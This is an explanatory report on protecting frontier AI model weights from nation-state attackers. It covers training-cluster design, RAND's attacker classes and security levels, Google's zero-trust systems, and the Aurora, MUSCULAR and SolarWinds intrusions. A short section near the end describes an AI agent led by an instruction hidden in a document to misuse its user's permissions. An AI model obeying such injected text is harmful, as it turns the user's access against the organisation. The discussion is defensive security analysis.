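# Defending AI labs against nation-state attackers: isolation inside training clusters and lessons from large technology firms

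## What an AI developer has to protect, and from whom

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Training one model occupies thousands of specialised processors for weeks or months, but the finished model is a set of files that can fit on a few ordinary disks. A foreign state could copy those files to obtain the model, learn how the developer made it and build its own, or damage the files to set a competitor back.

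In December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" AI companies (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The companies have responded by hiring from US intelligence, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. Much of their work will be ordinary corporate security, but spending heavily on it does not guarantee success. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research institute RAND that supplied most of the field's vocabulary, lists Google and Microsoft among the companies that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. The remaining difficulties come from how developers train and run models.

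### Inside a training cluster

A model's *weights* are the numbers it has learned, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A developer produces them on a *training cluster*, the connected accelerators, hosts, storage and software used for training. Operators publish few details of such systems, but Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes one in unusual detail. Lablup, which makes cluster-management software, helped run 63 servers in late 2025 on which the company Upstage trained Solar Open, a language model with 102 billion parameters.

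Each server, or *host*, has its own processors, operating system and memory, and eight *accelerators*, the chips that do the arithmetic of training. There are 504 accelerators in total. This is small by frontier standards (Meta used up to 16,384 for one of its Llama 3 models), but the kinds of parts are much the same.

During training, the weights are spread across many chips, in the accelerators' own memory. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models with up to 375 billion parameters, describes a setup in which each chip keeps a slice of the model. When the calculation reaches a given layer, the chips fetch the missing slices from one another, then discard them. The fast network between hosts, the *interconnect*, therefore carries the whole model repeatedly throughout the run. An intruder with full control of one host may not need to break into the others, because the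 rest of the model passes through that host.

The job periodically writes a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the weights, so that a crash loses hours of work instead of weeks. Solar Open's main training phase produced one about every 2.2 hours. For each checkpoint, every host wrote roughly 20 GB, or about 1.2 TB across the 60 hosts in use, and Lablup counted 523 checkpoints in 55 days. Over that period the data on the cluster's shared storage grew from about 450 TB to 963 TB, mostly because of accumulated checkpoints. The K2-Horizon team saved one every 250 training steps, deleted most of them later, and had a scheduled job copy finished checkpoints to Amazon's commercial storage service. Checkpointing is sound engineering against hardware failure, but it also leaves the model stored as many files in more than one place, and RAND lists extra, less secure copies among the ways weights can get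 out.

The *control plane* is the software layer above the hardware that schedules jobs and grants permissions across the cluster. Its scheduler assigns jobs to hosts. The K2-Horizon runs shared their machines with other workloads and had dedicated accounts that governed priority and preemption. Customers, teams or projects that share infrastructure in this way but should not reach one another's data are called *tenants*. Priority rules determine which jobs run first, but they don't control who can read whose files. An intruder who takes over the control plane could give a hostile job both priority and access to other tenants' files.

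Lablup's cluster also has three physically separate networks, for computation, storage and management. The operators say they separated them to stop the three kinds of traffic from slowing each other down. The separation is not a security boundary, because the hosts connect to all three networks.

People from five organisations worked on this one cluster: SK Telecom ran the cloud operations, Upstage developed the model, Lablup supplied the scheduler, Nvidia the accelerators and VAST Data the storage. They pooled their measurements in a single monitoring system. When starting a full-scale training job took more than eight hours, no one company's data revealed the cause, and they had to work together to cut the time to under eight minutes. A defender who wants to limit suppliers' access has to account for cases like this. Frontier developers depend on outsiders too. Morningstar's *Anthropic's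 IPO will be huge—and risky* notes that Anthropic spreads its computing across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others.

RAND distinguishes five settings in which a developer must protect a model's weights: training, research on the trained model, internal use, service to the public over the internet, and installation at another organisation's site. Public service probably creates the most copies. A forum post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, infers from the regions where cloud customers can use Claude that its weights are in many Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres. The inference is reasonable, since a model has to be in memory somewhere to answer. Research copies can be even less visible. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own machines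 and laptops, but expected this to become less common.

### What is worth taking or breaking

RAND puts the weights first because they combine all the expensive computing power, data and research that went into a model. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those expenses but still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND priced in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

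A thief could also continue training from stolen weights, even without the optimizer state, the running record that the training algorithm uses to steer its updates. The K2-Horizon team discarded that state partway through its largest run and continued from the weights alone for another 240,000 steps. A checkpoint from late in an unfinished run therefore deserves nearly as much protection as the final model.

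Training code and methods are small enough that an engineer can memorize an architecture and leave the building with it, and many people need to know it to do their jobs. Developers scrape much of their data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so secrecy protects less of its value, but someone who can alter the data may be able to alter the model.

Cryptographic keys and login credentials are valuable mainly because of what an attacker can do with them. A developer that encrypts its weights still has to protect the key that decrypts them. If a cluster runs only digitally signed software, an attacker with the signing key can sign malicious software that the cluster will accept as legitimate.

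Finally, a developer has to protect the *integrity* of a training run, meaning that nobody has tampered with it, and its *availability*, meaning that it keeps going. RAND's 2024 report set both aside, along with code and data, to concentrate on the copying of weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), from a task force of security engineers that drafts requirements for the highest level of protection, covers more. It lists as critical assets the models, the research and software behind them, the inputs that an attacker could poison and the outputs that an attacker could learn from, and it calls for confidentiality, integrity and availability for all of them.

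### Theft, sabotage and spying

These assets invite three kinds of operation, and a defence against one can be nearly useless against another.

*Theft* here means taking a working copy of the weights. The thief has to find the weights, read them and move them out of the owner's systems. Security engineers call this last step *exfiltration*. Because frontier models take up terabytes, a developer can watch for large transfers, restrict them, and keep the number of copies small. RAND adds that most legitimate work doesn't require free access to the full file, so a developer can put the weights behind software that answers questions without releasing them.

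*Sabotage* means changing a model or stopping its training. The attacker needs write access rather than read access and may send nothing out, so limiting outgoing data does not help. The defender has to control who can alter code, data and checkpoints, and has to keep earlier copies that are known to be clean.

Sabotage is hard to detect because training runs often go wrong on their own. In the two phases of K2-Horizon's largest run, the loss, which measures the model's error, suddenly spiked 376 times. The team usually resumed from the latest checkpoint, but 40 times it went back further. At one point it resumed from the same checkpoint more than forty times before training got past the problem. Hardware also fails often. Lablup cites 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training at Meta. Neither source discusses sabotage, but an attacker who wanted only to waste a rival's time could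 hide among failures like these. K2-Horizon's automatic monitor uses only the loss, so it would also miss a planted flaw that left the loss unchanged.

*Spying on research* means learning how a developer builds its models. The spy may need to take very little information. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up study on research secrets, notes that some of the most valuable ideas could leak through an overheard phone call. Network limits can't stop such a leak, so the defence depends on dividing up knowledge and vetting people. A stolen model works at once but stays as good as it was when stolen, while a stolen method can improve every later model if the spy's country has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

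The threats a developer wants to defend against also affect how it should construct its building. Thiergart and colleagues adapt the US government's construction rules for rooms that hold top-level secrets, applying a different subset depending on whether the developer fears only the theft of weights and keys or also sabotage and the loss of research. Law may come to draw similar distinctions. Anthropic (2026) proposes a regulatory framework that counts both the exfiltration of weights and their malicious modification as critical safety incidents.

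*Distillation* copies a model's capabilities without a break-in. The copier puts questions to the model through its public service and trains another model on the answers (Townsend, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, 2026). In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six China-based firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Cluster isolation does not protect against distillation, because the copier collects the answers through the same service that customers use.

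### Why nobody can recall a copied model

A developer cannot undo the theft of model weights. The developer still has the original, so nothing is visibly missing, and the copy runs without any connection to the developer's systems. Whoever holds the copy can make more copies and use the model without the restrictions and monitoring that the developer applies to customers. By contrast, a developer can replace a stolen password, revoke a key and restart an interrupted run. Even a corrupted run is recoverable if a clean checkpoint survives. The deepest rollback in K2-Horizon's largest run discarded 4,217 steps, about 1% of the total.

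Models have already leaked on a small scale. RAND cites leaks from Meta and the French company Mistral, and considers that at least one of the two models was among the leading systems of its day and could not be recovered. Legal requests to take copies down have some force against large models because these are more likely to run in commercial data centres, according to the US telecommunications agency NTIA, and a court order can reach a commercial host. It probably could not reach a foreign intelligence service with its own data centres. A stolen model loses value as better ones appear, but its owner cannot speed that up. Developers therefore have to put nearly all their effort against theft into preventing it.

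### Five classes of attacker

The effort a developer needs to put into defense depends on the attacker. RAND sorts attacks into five classes of *operational capacity*, OC1 to OC5, each defined by the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What the attackers start with | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks |
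| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack tools | Individual hackers; groups on low-priority jobs |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
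| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

The classes divide a continuum and rest on expert judgement, drawn from RAND's interviews with 32 specialists from government, industry and AI companies. OC3 is unusual because it groups a crime syndicate with a single unhappy researcher who has few resources but already has access. RAND puts them together because it thinks they cost about the same to defend against.

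The tenfold budget increase from OC3 to OC4 in the table understates the difference between them, because a state has already paid for most of what it uses. Spread among 100 people for a year, $10 million is $100,000 each, which barely covers a salary. For this reason, RAND warns against estimating the cost of an attack by adding up the prices of its parts. A *zero-day*, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, may cost a criminal group half a million dollars, while a state takes one from a stockpile and can use it against several targets. Such flaws are not rare. OpenSSL, the software that secures a large share of internet connections, had 21 publicly reported high-severity flaws in nine years, and RAND expects capable attackers to hold several unreported ones at any time.

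States also have means of attack that spending on software can't buy. They can bribe or blackmail an employee, or place a candidate in a job. They can intercept communications with legal cover at home. Tampering with hardware before delivery requires physical access or a relationship with the manufacturer, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge far harder for the two lowest classes of attacker to obtain. RAND rates eight of its 38 attack routes as feasible only for OC4 or OC5. States can also wait, and most of the advanced groups RAND describes go undiscovered for years.

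None of this requires a state to use unusual methods. It can use a leaked password, as other attackers do, and it can buy one. The Israeli research institute INSS (2026) describes how state groups use online criminal markets to get stolen data, malware and ready-made access to networks. When a break-in begins with a criminal's tools, the developer may therefore learn little from them about who is behind it.

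AI further blurs the boundaries between the lower classes. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that state-associated groups already use AI tools in cyber operations. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI of April 2026 had made offensive skills much more widely available than the models of 2025 had. RAND defines its classes by what a number of people could do, so one person with good AI agents can move up a class without hiring anyone. The agents do not supply a recruited insider or a cooperative chip factory, so the gap between OC3 and OC4 will probably close more slowly than the gaps between the lower classes.

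Whether a developer faces OC4 or OC5 operations depends mostly on how badly some state wants what the developer has. The top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. Thiergart and colleagues expect a developer to face OC5 instead of OC4 operations when it approaches fully automated AI research, because a rival would then have strong reasons to acquire the system or to stop it.

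### Five levels of protection

RAND defines five *security levels*, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the attacker class with the same number. The levels are cumulative, and each has a benchmark list of measures.

| Level | What it should achieve | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely stops OC1 | Commercial security products, multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Likely stops most OC2 attacks | Good practice applied everywhere; weights on servers only, never on laptops |
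| SL3 | Likely stops OC3 | Access to weights only through software that hinders copying; an insider-threat programme; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Likely stops most OC4 operations | Hardware limits on the rate of outgoing data; encryption of weights even during use; four independent layers |
| SL5 | "Could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use; eight independent layers |

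The wording is deliberately weaker at the top of the scale. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. It also describes the benchmarks as informational rather than as a certification standard. A developer can reasonably aim for different levels for different assets, such as SL4 for its weights and SL2 for its research methods.

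The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. This disagreement matters in practice because outside reviews have reportedly placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*, 2026).

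## Access by verified identity: what Google rebuilt after state intrusions

Companies have traditionally protected their internal systems with a *perimeter*. A firewall separates the company's network from the internet, and a computer inside the firewall can reach most internal services. Ward (2014) pointed out in *BeyondCorp*, the first paper on Google's alternative, that an attacker who gets through the perimeter has relatively easy access to the network behind it.

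Under *zero trust*, being inside the network gives a computer no extra access. A service grants a request only after verifying the user, the device and, when one program calls another, the calling program. The name is slightly exaggerated, because the company still has to trust the keys that prove identity, its records of which devices are secure, and the software that makes access decisions. Firewalls also remain in use. Google still runs a protected entry point that absorbs floods of hostile traffic, but getting through it doesn't give anyone permission to read data.

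Google moved to this design after a break-in from China. The news that US and British agencies were copying its internal traffic then gave it another reason not to trust its own network.

### Operation Aurora

In mid-December 2009 Google detected intruders in its corporate systems. A month later, its blog post *A new approach to China* (2010) disclosed that the intruders had stolen intellectual property and targeted at least twenty other large companies. Google believed a main goal was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. The intruders apparently reached only two accounts, and saw subject lines and account details such as the creation date, but no message text.

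The campaign, which became known as Operation Aurora, had more than 30 victims, according to CIO Dive. Citing the security company McAfee, CIO Dive reports that the attackers used a zero-day vulnerability in Internet Explorer and targeted phishing. They then escalated their access and went through trade secrets.

Walker (2022), Google's president of global affairs, later said the company had built high walls, but that intruders who got past them had "wide internal access". He said the attack led Google to set up Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days in its own and other companies' software, and to begin BeyondCorp, the zero-trust system for its staff.

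BeyondCorp would probably not have kept the Aurora intruders off the first laptop, because it checks whether a device has the latest security patches, and a zero-day has no patch. It could have limited how much they reached from that laptop. An AI developer should likewise expect zero trust to limit lateral movement (an intruder's progress from the first system to others) more than it prevents the first break-in.

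### The tapped links between data centres

In October 2013 the Washington Post reported, based on documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA and its British counterpart GCHQ had tapped the cables connecting Google's and Yahoo's data centres. The project, called MUSCULAR, sent 181 million records to NSA headquarters in 30 days. The Tico Times reprinted the report as *NSA infiltrates links to Yahoo, Google data centers worldwide, Snowden documents say* (2013).

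Google encrypted the connection between a user and the edge of its network, then removed the encryption there. Behind that edge, data moved between sites in readable form over fibre that Google had bought or leased for its own use. GCHQ and the NSA could therefore collect it without breaking into a data centre. GCHQ copied the whole flow into a buffer that held three to five days of traffic. NSA tools then decoded Google's internal data formats and picked out what the agency wanted.

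Google's encryption work began before the tapping became public. The company approved the project in 2012 and accelerated it in June 2013, according to The Japan Times' *Google races to keep out government spies* (2013), published the month before the disclosure. By March 2014, Google was encrypting every Gmail message that moved between its data centres, and it said in *Staying at the forefront of email security and reliability* that the previous summer's revelations had made this a priority.

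Google later extended encryption to traffic inside its buildings. Its Application Layer Transport Security (ALTS) system protects messages between Google's services. In 2017, ALTS checked every message for tampering, but encryption was optional unless the traffic left a site Google controlled, in which case it was automatic (Google, 2017). By April 2025, ALTS encrypted all its traffic by default, according to Google's *Encryption in transit*. Where the hardware allows, special network cards encrypt the traffic, using a separate key for each connection.

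An AI developer can adopt this measure almost unchanged. It has a strong reason to, because developers copy checkpoints between sites and cloud providers, and anyone who records one unencrypted transfer has the model. Such a tap requires no access to either end and leaves nothing in the developer's logs.

Encrypting traffic between buildings may not protect a model inside the training cluster. Google says that the very fast links between accelerators in its AI supercomputers are separate from the networks its encryption paper describes. Those links may still be encrypted, but a developer can't assume that they are. Encryption between buildings also doesn't protect the model from an intruder who already controls one of the hosts it passes through during training.

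### BeyondCorp: checking the person and the laptop

BeyondCorp decides whether an employee can open an internal application (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016). Suppose an engineer in a café tries to open the company's billing system. The laptop presents a certificate, a cryptographic credential that identifies the device. A *gateway* in front of the application refers the request to a central engine, which allows or denies it based on the access policy, the application requested, the user's current credentials and the laptop's *trust tier*.

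The tier reflects how much Google trusts the device at that moment. To reach a high tier, a laptop might need an encrypted disk, working management software and the latest security patches. Each application requires a minimum tier, so a laptop that has missed some minor patches can still open less sensitive applications, while one with a reported infection may reach only the services that repair it. A change in a device's state usually takes effect at the gateways in less than a second.

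A thief gains little by copying the certificate to another computer, because the system detects the same certificate on two machines with different hardware details and lowers the tier. Google also makes credentials expire sooner on the most trusted devices and checks more often that the user is present, since these devices can reach the most valuable data.

Much of the difficulty was in keeping accurate records of the devices. Google's inventory drew on more than 15 sources and took in about three million changes a day. One source identified machines by serial number, another by hard drive, and another by network address. Repair staff also moved parts between laptops. Sometimes a single record described two machines, and someone had to compare the physical labels to separate them.

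Google also had to avoid locking out its own staff, so it simulated the new rules on real traffic before enforcing them. The simulation revealed some supposedly retired services that were still running for no clear purpose. Services that could not comply got exceptions, each with a named owner and an expiry date.

A young AI company can copy most of this, and has fewer laptops and old services to deal with. But BeyondCorp controls access at the level of the application. If the application is a login server for the training cluster, BeyondCorp controls whether a researcher can log in, and other controls have to limit which checkpoints the researcher can read. A state that has recruited the researcher, or controls the researcher's laptop while it still appears healthy, passes BeyondCorp's check.

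#### Hardware security keys

An attacker can steal a password by setting up a false login page, collecting the password and any code sent by phone, and entering both on the real page within seconds. A *hardware security key* is a small device that prevents this. It holds a secret that never leaves the device, and it answers a login request with a signature tied to the website's address. A signature made for the false address does not work on the real one, so the attacker does not get a usable login even if the user is fooled.

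Google lists these phishing-resistant keys among the tools that protect access to its sensitive data. They are the easiest of the measures here for an AI developer to adopt, because a company can buy and require them without owning a data centre or changing how researchers work.

Security keys don't protect a session that is already open. Malware on a laptop can wait for the employee to log in and then send its own requests. One response is to require another touch of the key before a risky operation. *Beyond Zero*, a Google paper (Valente and Zalewski, 2026), gives the example of an administrator who suddenly looks up basic facts about a familiar system, then attempts a rapid series of risky operations. The access system halts the operations until the administrator touches the key. This stops a remote intruder, unless the employee has been tricked into touching the key or is working with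 the intruder.

### BeyondProd: following one request

Most requests inside a data centre come from programs, which can't be verified by inspecting a laptop or having someone touch a security key. *BeyondProd* applies zero trust to these programs, which Google calls *services*. Each service has its own cryptographic identity, which other services check instead of its network address.

A service's identity depends on the machine running it. When a machine starts up, Google's system checks the digital signatures on its firmware and operating system, with the help of a dedicated security chip where the hardware has one. A machine that fails can't decrypt its own credential. Without that credential it can't receive the identity of any service, so it can't pose as the mail or storage system.

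Google's May 2024 description of BeyondProd follows a user's request for personal data through the checks:

1. The request arrives at the guarded entrance, which forwards it over an ALTS connection to the application, for example the part of Gmail that displays messages.
2. The application has a central service authenticate the user, and receives a short-lived *ticket* that vouches for that user.
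3. The application requests the data from a storage service and passes the ticket along.
4. The storage service checks that the application has a valid certificate, which implies a sound host and approved code. It also checks that this application may call it, that the ticket is valid and that this user may see this data.
5. If any check fails, the storage service refuses. If a chain of services lies between the application and the data, each one repeats the checks.

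The ticket limits what an intruder gains by taking over the application. The intruder cannot open an arbitrary mailbox with the application's identity alone, because the storage service also requires proof that the mailbox's owner is making a request. The intruder can still abuse the tickets of people who use the application while it is compromised. Google says that some parts of its infrastructure do not use all of these technologies.

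An AI developer could apply the same checks to its checkpoint storage. The storage service would release a file only to a known job, running on a verified host and started by someone authorized to use that model. This would stop an attacker with a stolen researcher account from fetching another team's weights with an improvised program.

This approach suits training less well than email for two reasons. A training job runs for weeks, so a ticket that lasts minutes soon expires, and the job has to rely on its own identity for most of the run. The job also has a legitimate need to read the whole model when it resumes from a checkpoint, whereas Gmail's storage can release one mailbox and withhold a billion others. Identity checks can limit who gets the weights, but a permitted request still covers the whole model.

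Identity checks also depend on the keys used to sign credentials. An attacker who steals one can forge credentials that pass the checks, as state intruders did at Microsoft.

### Binary Authorization: following one code change

The storage service in that example relies on the application running approved code. An employee who could secretly alter the application, or an outsider using that employee's account, could make it read data for them and still pass every check. Google addresses this risk with *Binary Authorization for Borg*. Borg is the control plane that schedules jobs on Google's machines, and a *binary* is a program in the form that a computer runs.

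Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes how a code change becomes a binary. A developer submits the change to a central store, where at least one other engineer must approve it. A locked-down build system, separate from the people who request builds, turns the approved source into a binary and signs a record of the source code, outside components and settings it used. Changing the binary afterward invalidates the signature.

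The developer then submits the job to Borg. Before starting it, Borg's central controller compares the signed record with a policy for that service. The usual policy requires that the code came from the central store and that the job's settings were also reviewed. Without the settings review, an attacker could change where the job sends data without changing its code. If the job complies, the controller issues the certificate that gives it the service's identity. Otherwise the job doesn't start, even if the person who submitted it is authorized to run that service.

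At least once a day, another process checks running jobs against current policy and alerts the owners of any that no longer comply. Policy changes require a review. In an emergency, a developer can bypass the block by giving a reason, and Google's central security team receives an alert and a record of the code.

This is the strongest of Google's measures against sabotage, because it controls who can change the software that runs. It still depends on the reviewer noticing a malicious change. Google also admits that it often lacks the same review controls over every change outsiders make to the open-source code it uses, and AI developers use a great deal of such code.

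#### Research code

Applying this to AI research is harder. Google says that "iterative development of machine learning code" is poorly suited to human review before deployment. A researcher may change an experiment many times in a day and discard most versions. Waiting for a colleague to review each change would slow the work, and a colleague who had to approve forty a day would probably approve them without reading them. Google says it compensates with other controls in these cases, but doesn't specify them.

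In its June 2026 description of its production security, Google similarly accepts that some experiments have to run without Binary Authorization, and gives the example of an experiment on public data. An AI developer can't rely on this exception much, because its experiments often read the weights, which are its most valuable files. Experiment code is also the code that changes fastest.

A partial solution is to require that some code be traceable without requiring approval before it runs. Google lets services without sensitive data follow a looser policy, which requires only that a running program can be traced to its source code. Google keeps that code for at least 18 months. An AI developer could run experiments under a similar rule and require full review only for code that changes slowly: the scheduler, the storage service and the programs that load and save checkpoints. Traceability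 would not stop a malicious experiment, but it would let investigators find out exactly what ran, which is much more useful after sabotage than after theft.

Code is only part of what determines a model's behaviour. Grzelak, Olive and Pande, in *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*, note that a change to training data can matter as much as a change to code, and that reviewing changes to a dataset with billions of entries is much harder. They recommend tamper-evident records of where each dataset came from. They also warn that some model file formats can contain hidden code that runs when a program loads the file. A reviewed program that loads such a file can therefore run code that nobody reviewed. Safer formats remove this problem with little effort because they store only the weights and a description of them.

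### Administration without one person's unchecked access

Engineers have traditionally repaired remote machines through a *shell*, a command line that lets them run anything on the machine. They usually open it with a tool called SSH. An attacker with an administrator's shell can copy credentials or change a running job without going through code review.

According to Google's 2026 description, the company aims to end *unilateral* access, which a person can use without anyone else's approval. Most staff no longer have a shell on production machines. For routine work, they instead use tools that offer a short list of fixed commands. For less predictable work, they use a *safe proxy*, a program that checks each command before passing it on. Showing a machine's memory use might need no approval, but deleting files needs approval from a second person. Google's name for this two-party control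 is multi-party authorization.

Google has also removed most standing privileges. An engineer who is eligible for a powerful role has to give a reason and get a colleague's approval to use it, typically for less than a day. For the most sensitive services, a security team audits every such grant afterwards. *Core dumps*, the copies of a program's memory that a computer saves after a crash, are useful for debugging, but Google turns them off because they can contain secret keys.

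The one remaining exception is a set of emergency SSH keys, which Google keeps offline on tamper-resistant hardware in case the approval system itself fails. A person can use one of these keys alone, and Google records the whole session.

More than 16 years after Aurora, Google has not finished this work. For its *foundational* services, such as those that manage identities, it allows no unilateral access even in emergencies, apart from the lockout exception. In 2026 Google says that "most" production services use the highest levels of these controls and of Binary Authorization, whereas its June 2024 version said "many other" services did. The change in wording suggests progress, but Google gives no percentage, and it keeps a register of justified exceptions.

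AI researchers have good reasons to want a shell. When a training run stalls across hundreds of hosts, they may not know in advance which commands will reveal the cause. Google's engineers had the same objection, and a few teams that work on low-level infrastructure keep shell access with a second person's approval. Development teams also keep it on test machines that run no production services. (Google separates sensitive jobs from experimental ones by running them on different machines.)

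A developer could follow that division by letting researchers freely use machines with small or public models and requiring approval on machines with frontier weights. It could also record which commands researchers use and turn the common ones into fixed tools, so that approvals stay rare enough for people to take them seriously. Google's staffing is harder to copy. Google can usually find a second qualified engineer at three in the morning, but a team of six may have only one person who understands the failure, and approval from someone who doesn't understand the command adds little protection.

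### When the user is an AI agent

Google designed BeyondCorp on the assumptions that users were human, worked at human speed and needed access to whole applications. Valente and Zalewski argue that AI agents break all three. An agent often acts with the full permissions of the person who started it, which can be far more than its task requires. If someone hides a malicious instruction in a document that the agent reads, the agent can misuse those permissions while presenting a valid identity.

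In one example, an agent with permission to read sales reports tries to open a confidential strategy document. BeyondCorp allows this because the user, the agent and the machine all pass its checks. Under the proposed model, *Beyond Zero*, the system checks the specific action on that document. It finds that the user covers financial-services accounts in one region and has no assignment involving company strategy. The user must then confirm that they intended the request and get approval from the team that owns the document. If the user fails these checks and a slower review finds signs of theft, the system cuts off the user's access.

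Fixed rules set minimum restrictions that no automated judgement can relax, and an AI system adds more according to context. The design is attractive for AI developers, whose own agents may handle research code and weights, but it is much less proven than BeyondCorp. *Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026) reports that Google's early prototypes and deployments detect abuse better, but gives no figures. The system also needs information about what each person is supposed to be working on. That may be easier to provide for a salesperson with a fixed region than for a researcher whose new idea requires a different model the next day.

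### Google's head start, and rented machines

Adkins and Ramamoorthy describe the move to zero trust as a nearly decade-long push. In Aspen Security Forum's *Innovating to Meet the Challenges of Today–and the Threats of Tomorrow*, Google acknowledged that rebuilding its infrastructure was expensive and time-consuming. Google also had unusual advantages. Most of its teams already used the same code repository, build system and scheduler, and code review was routine, so Google could add a check in one place and have it apply almost everywhere. It could also put its own security chip in its servers.

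A young AI company usually rents its machines, sometimes from several providers, and can rent some of the security controls too. Google's *Mapping BeyondProd security principles to the blueprint* matches parts of BeyondProd to commercial products that give each job an identity and let only approved services communicate. The customer still has to configure these products correctly. For example, Google's cloud automatically encrypts traffic between a customer's virtual machines when they use internal network addresses, but not when they use external ones. A company with three providers must learn three sets of these rules, and a mistake in any of them can give an attacker a way in.

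Renting compute also leaves the provider in control of part of the system. The provider checks the firmware, employs the technicians and administers the hosts. A developer can require two of its own employees to approve every access to the weights, but that rule does not bind the provider's administrators. The developer has to rely on the provider's controls, or on hardware that prevents the provider from accessing the weights.

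A young company has the advantage of fewer existing systems to convert. When Google introduced Binary Authorization, it began by logging violations without blocking them, according to *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025). That avoided disruption, but its operations staff ended up spending more time fixing problems than preventing them. For new projects, Google now usually starts blocking violations almost immediately, after a brief trial to check that the rules are right. An AI developer building a new cluster can do the same before its researchers come to depend on unrestricted access.

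## Keys, old accounts and suppliers: how states entered large technology firms

A company that adopts zero trust still has points of *concentrated trust*, where a single key, account, build system or supplier gives whoever controls it access to much else. A key that signs everyone's login is a far more severe case than an ordinary employee's laptop, which can reach only what that employee can reach.

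Microsoft (2026) says in its annual review of digital threats that attacks increasingly move through the trusted relationships that connect identities, software suppliers, partners and cloud platforms. Three well-documented state intrusions used such relationships.

| | SolarWinds | Storm-0558 | Midnight Blizzard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR | A group affiliated with China | The SVR |
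| Point of concentrated trust | The system that built a widely used program | A key that signed login tokens | An old test application with corporate access |
| Entry | Unknown route, by January 2019 | Forged tokens, by 15 May 2023 | Guessed password, late November 2023 |
| Discovery | 12 December 2020 | 15 June 2023 | 12 January 2024 |
| Time undetected | About 23 months | At least a month | Six or seven weeks |
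| Who noticed | FireEye, a security company that was itself a victim | The US State Department, a customer | Microsoft |
| What the attackers took | Probably source code; access to customers' networks | Email, including about 60,000 messages from the State Department | Executives' email, then access to source code |

### SolarWinds: clean source code, altered program

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software monitors and manages the devices on a customer's network. US agencies used it widely, so an attacker who could alter Orion could get into many government networks at once. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports in *Cybersecurity* (2022) that the SVR was inside SolarWinds as early as January 2019.

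SolarWinds found that the intruders spent at least nine months stealing credentials and studying the company's development systems and email. In October 2019 they tested whether they could insert code into Orion. They began the real insertions on 20 February 2020, according to SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*. Customers received the altered versions between March and June, and in June the intruders removed their code from SolarWinds' systems.

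The SolarWinds attackers left the stored source code unchanged and used a tool in the *build environment*, the machines that turn source code into a finished program, to add a backdoor called SUNBURST during the build. An engineer reviewing the source would have found nothing wrong, and a program signed after the build would have carried a valid signature despite the backdoor. Google's Binary Authorization would also fail if an intruder controlled its build system.

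Several organisations saw part of the attack before anyone understood it. On 5 October 2020 Palo Alto Networks, a security company that ran Orion, blocked an attempt to run malicious code on its Orion server. It told SolarWinds, but thought the incident was isolated. SolarWinds later identified two customer inquiries that may have been related. It had investigated one with the customer and two outside security companies without finding the cause. FireEye told SolarWinds about the backdoor on 12 December, according to the Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response*. GAO's *SolarWinds cyberattack demands significant federal and private sector response* reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal agencies to respond the next day.

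Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an altered version of Orion, but SolarWinds estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of them. Nine federal agencies were among the victims (Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents*). Much of the gap exists because the attackers chose their targets, but isolation also protected some customers. The backdoor did nothing on Orion servers without internet access because it could not contact the attackers. An AI developer can easily copy this protection, since a server that runs a supplier's monitoring tool rarely needs open access to the internet.

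SolarWinds never learned how the intruders first got in. It ruled out a known, unpatched flaw, leaving a zero-day, password guessing and tricking an employee as the most likely routes. It has since built its software in three separate environments with separate credentials and compared the results. An intruder would have to make matching changes in all three to repeat the attack.

### Storm-0558: one key for every mailbox

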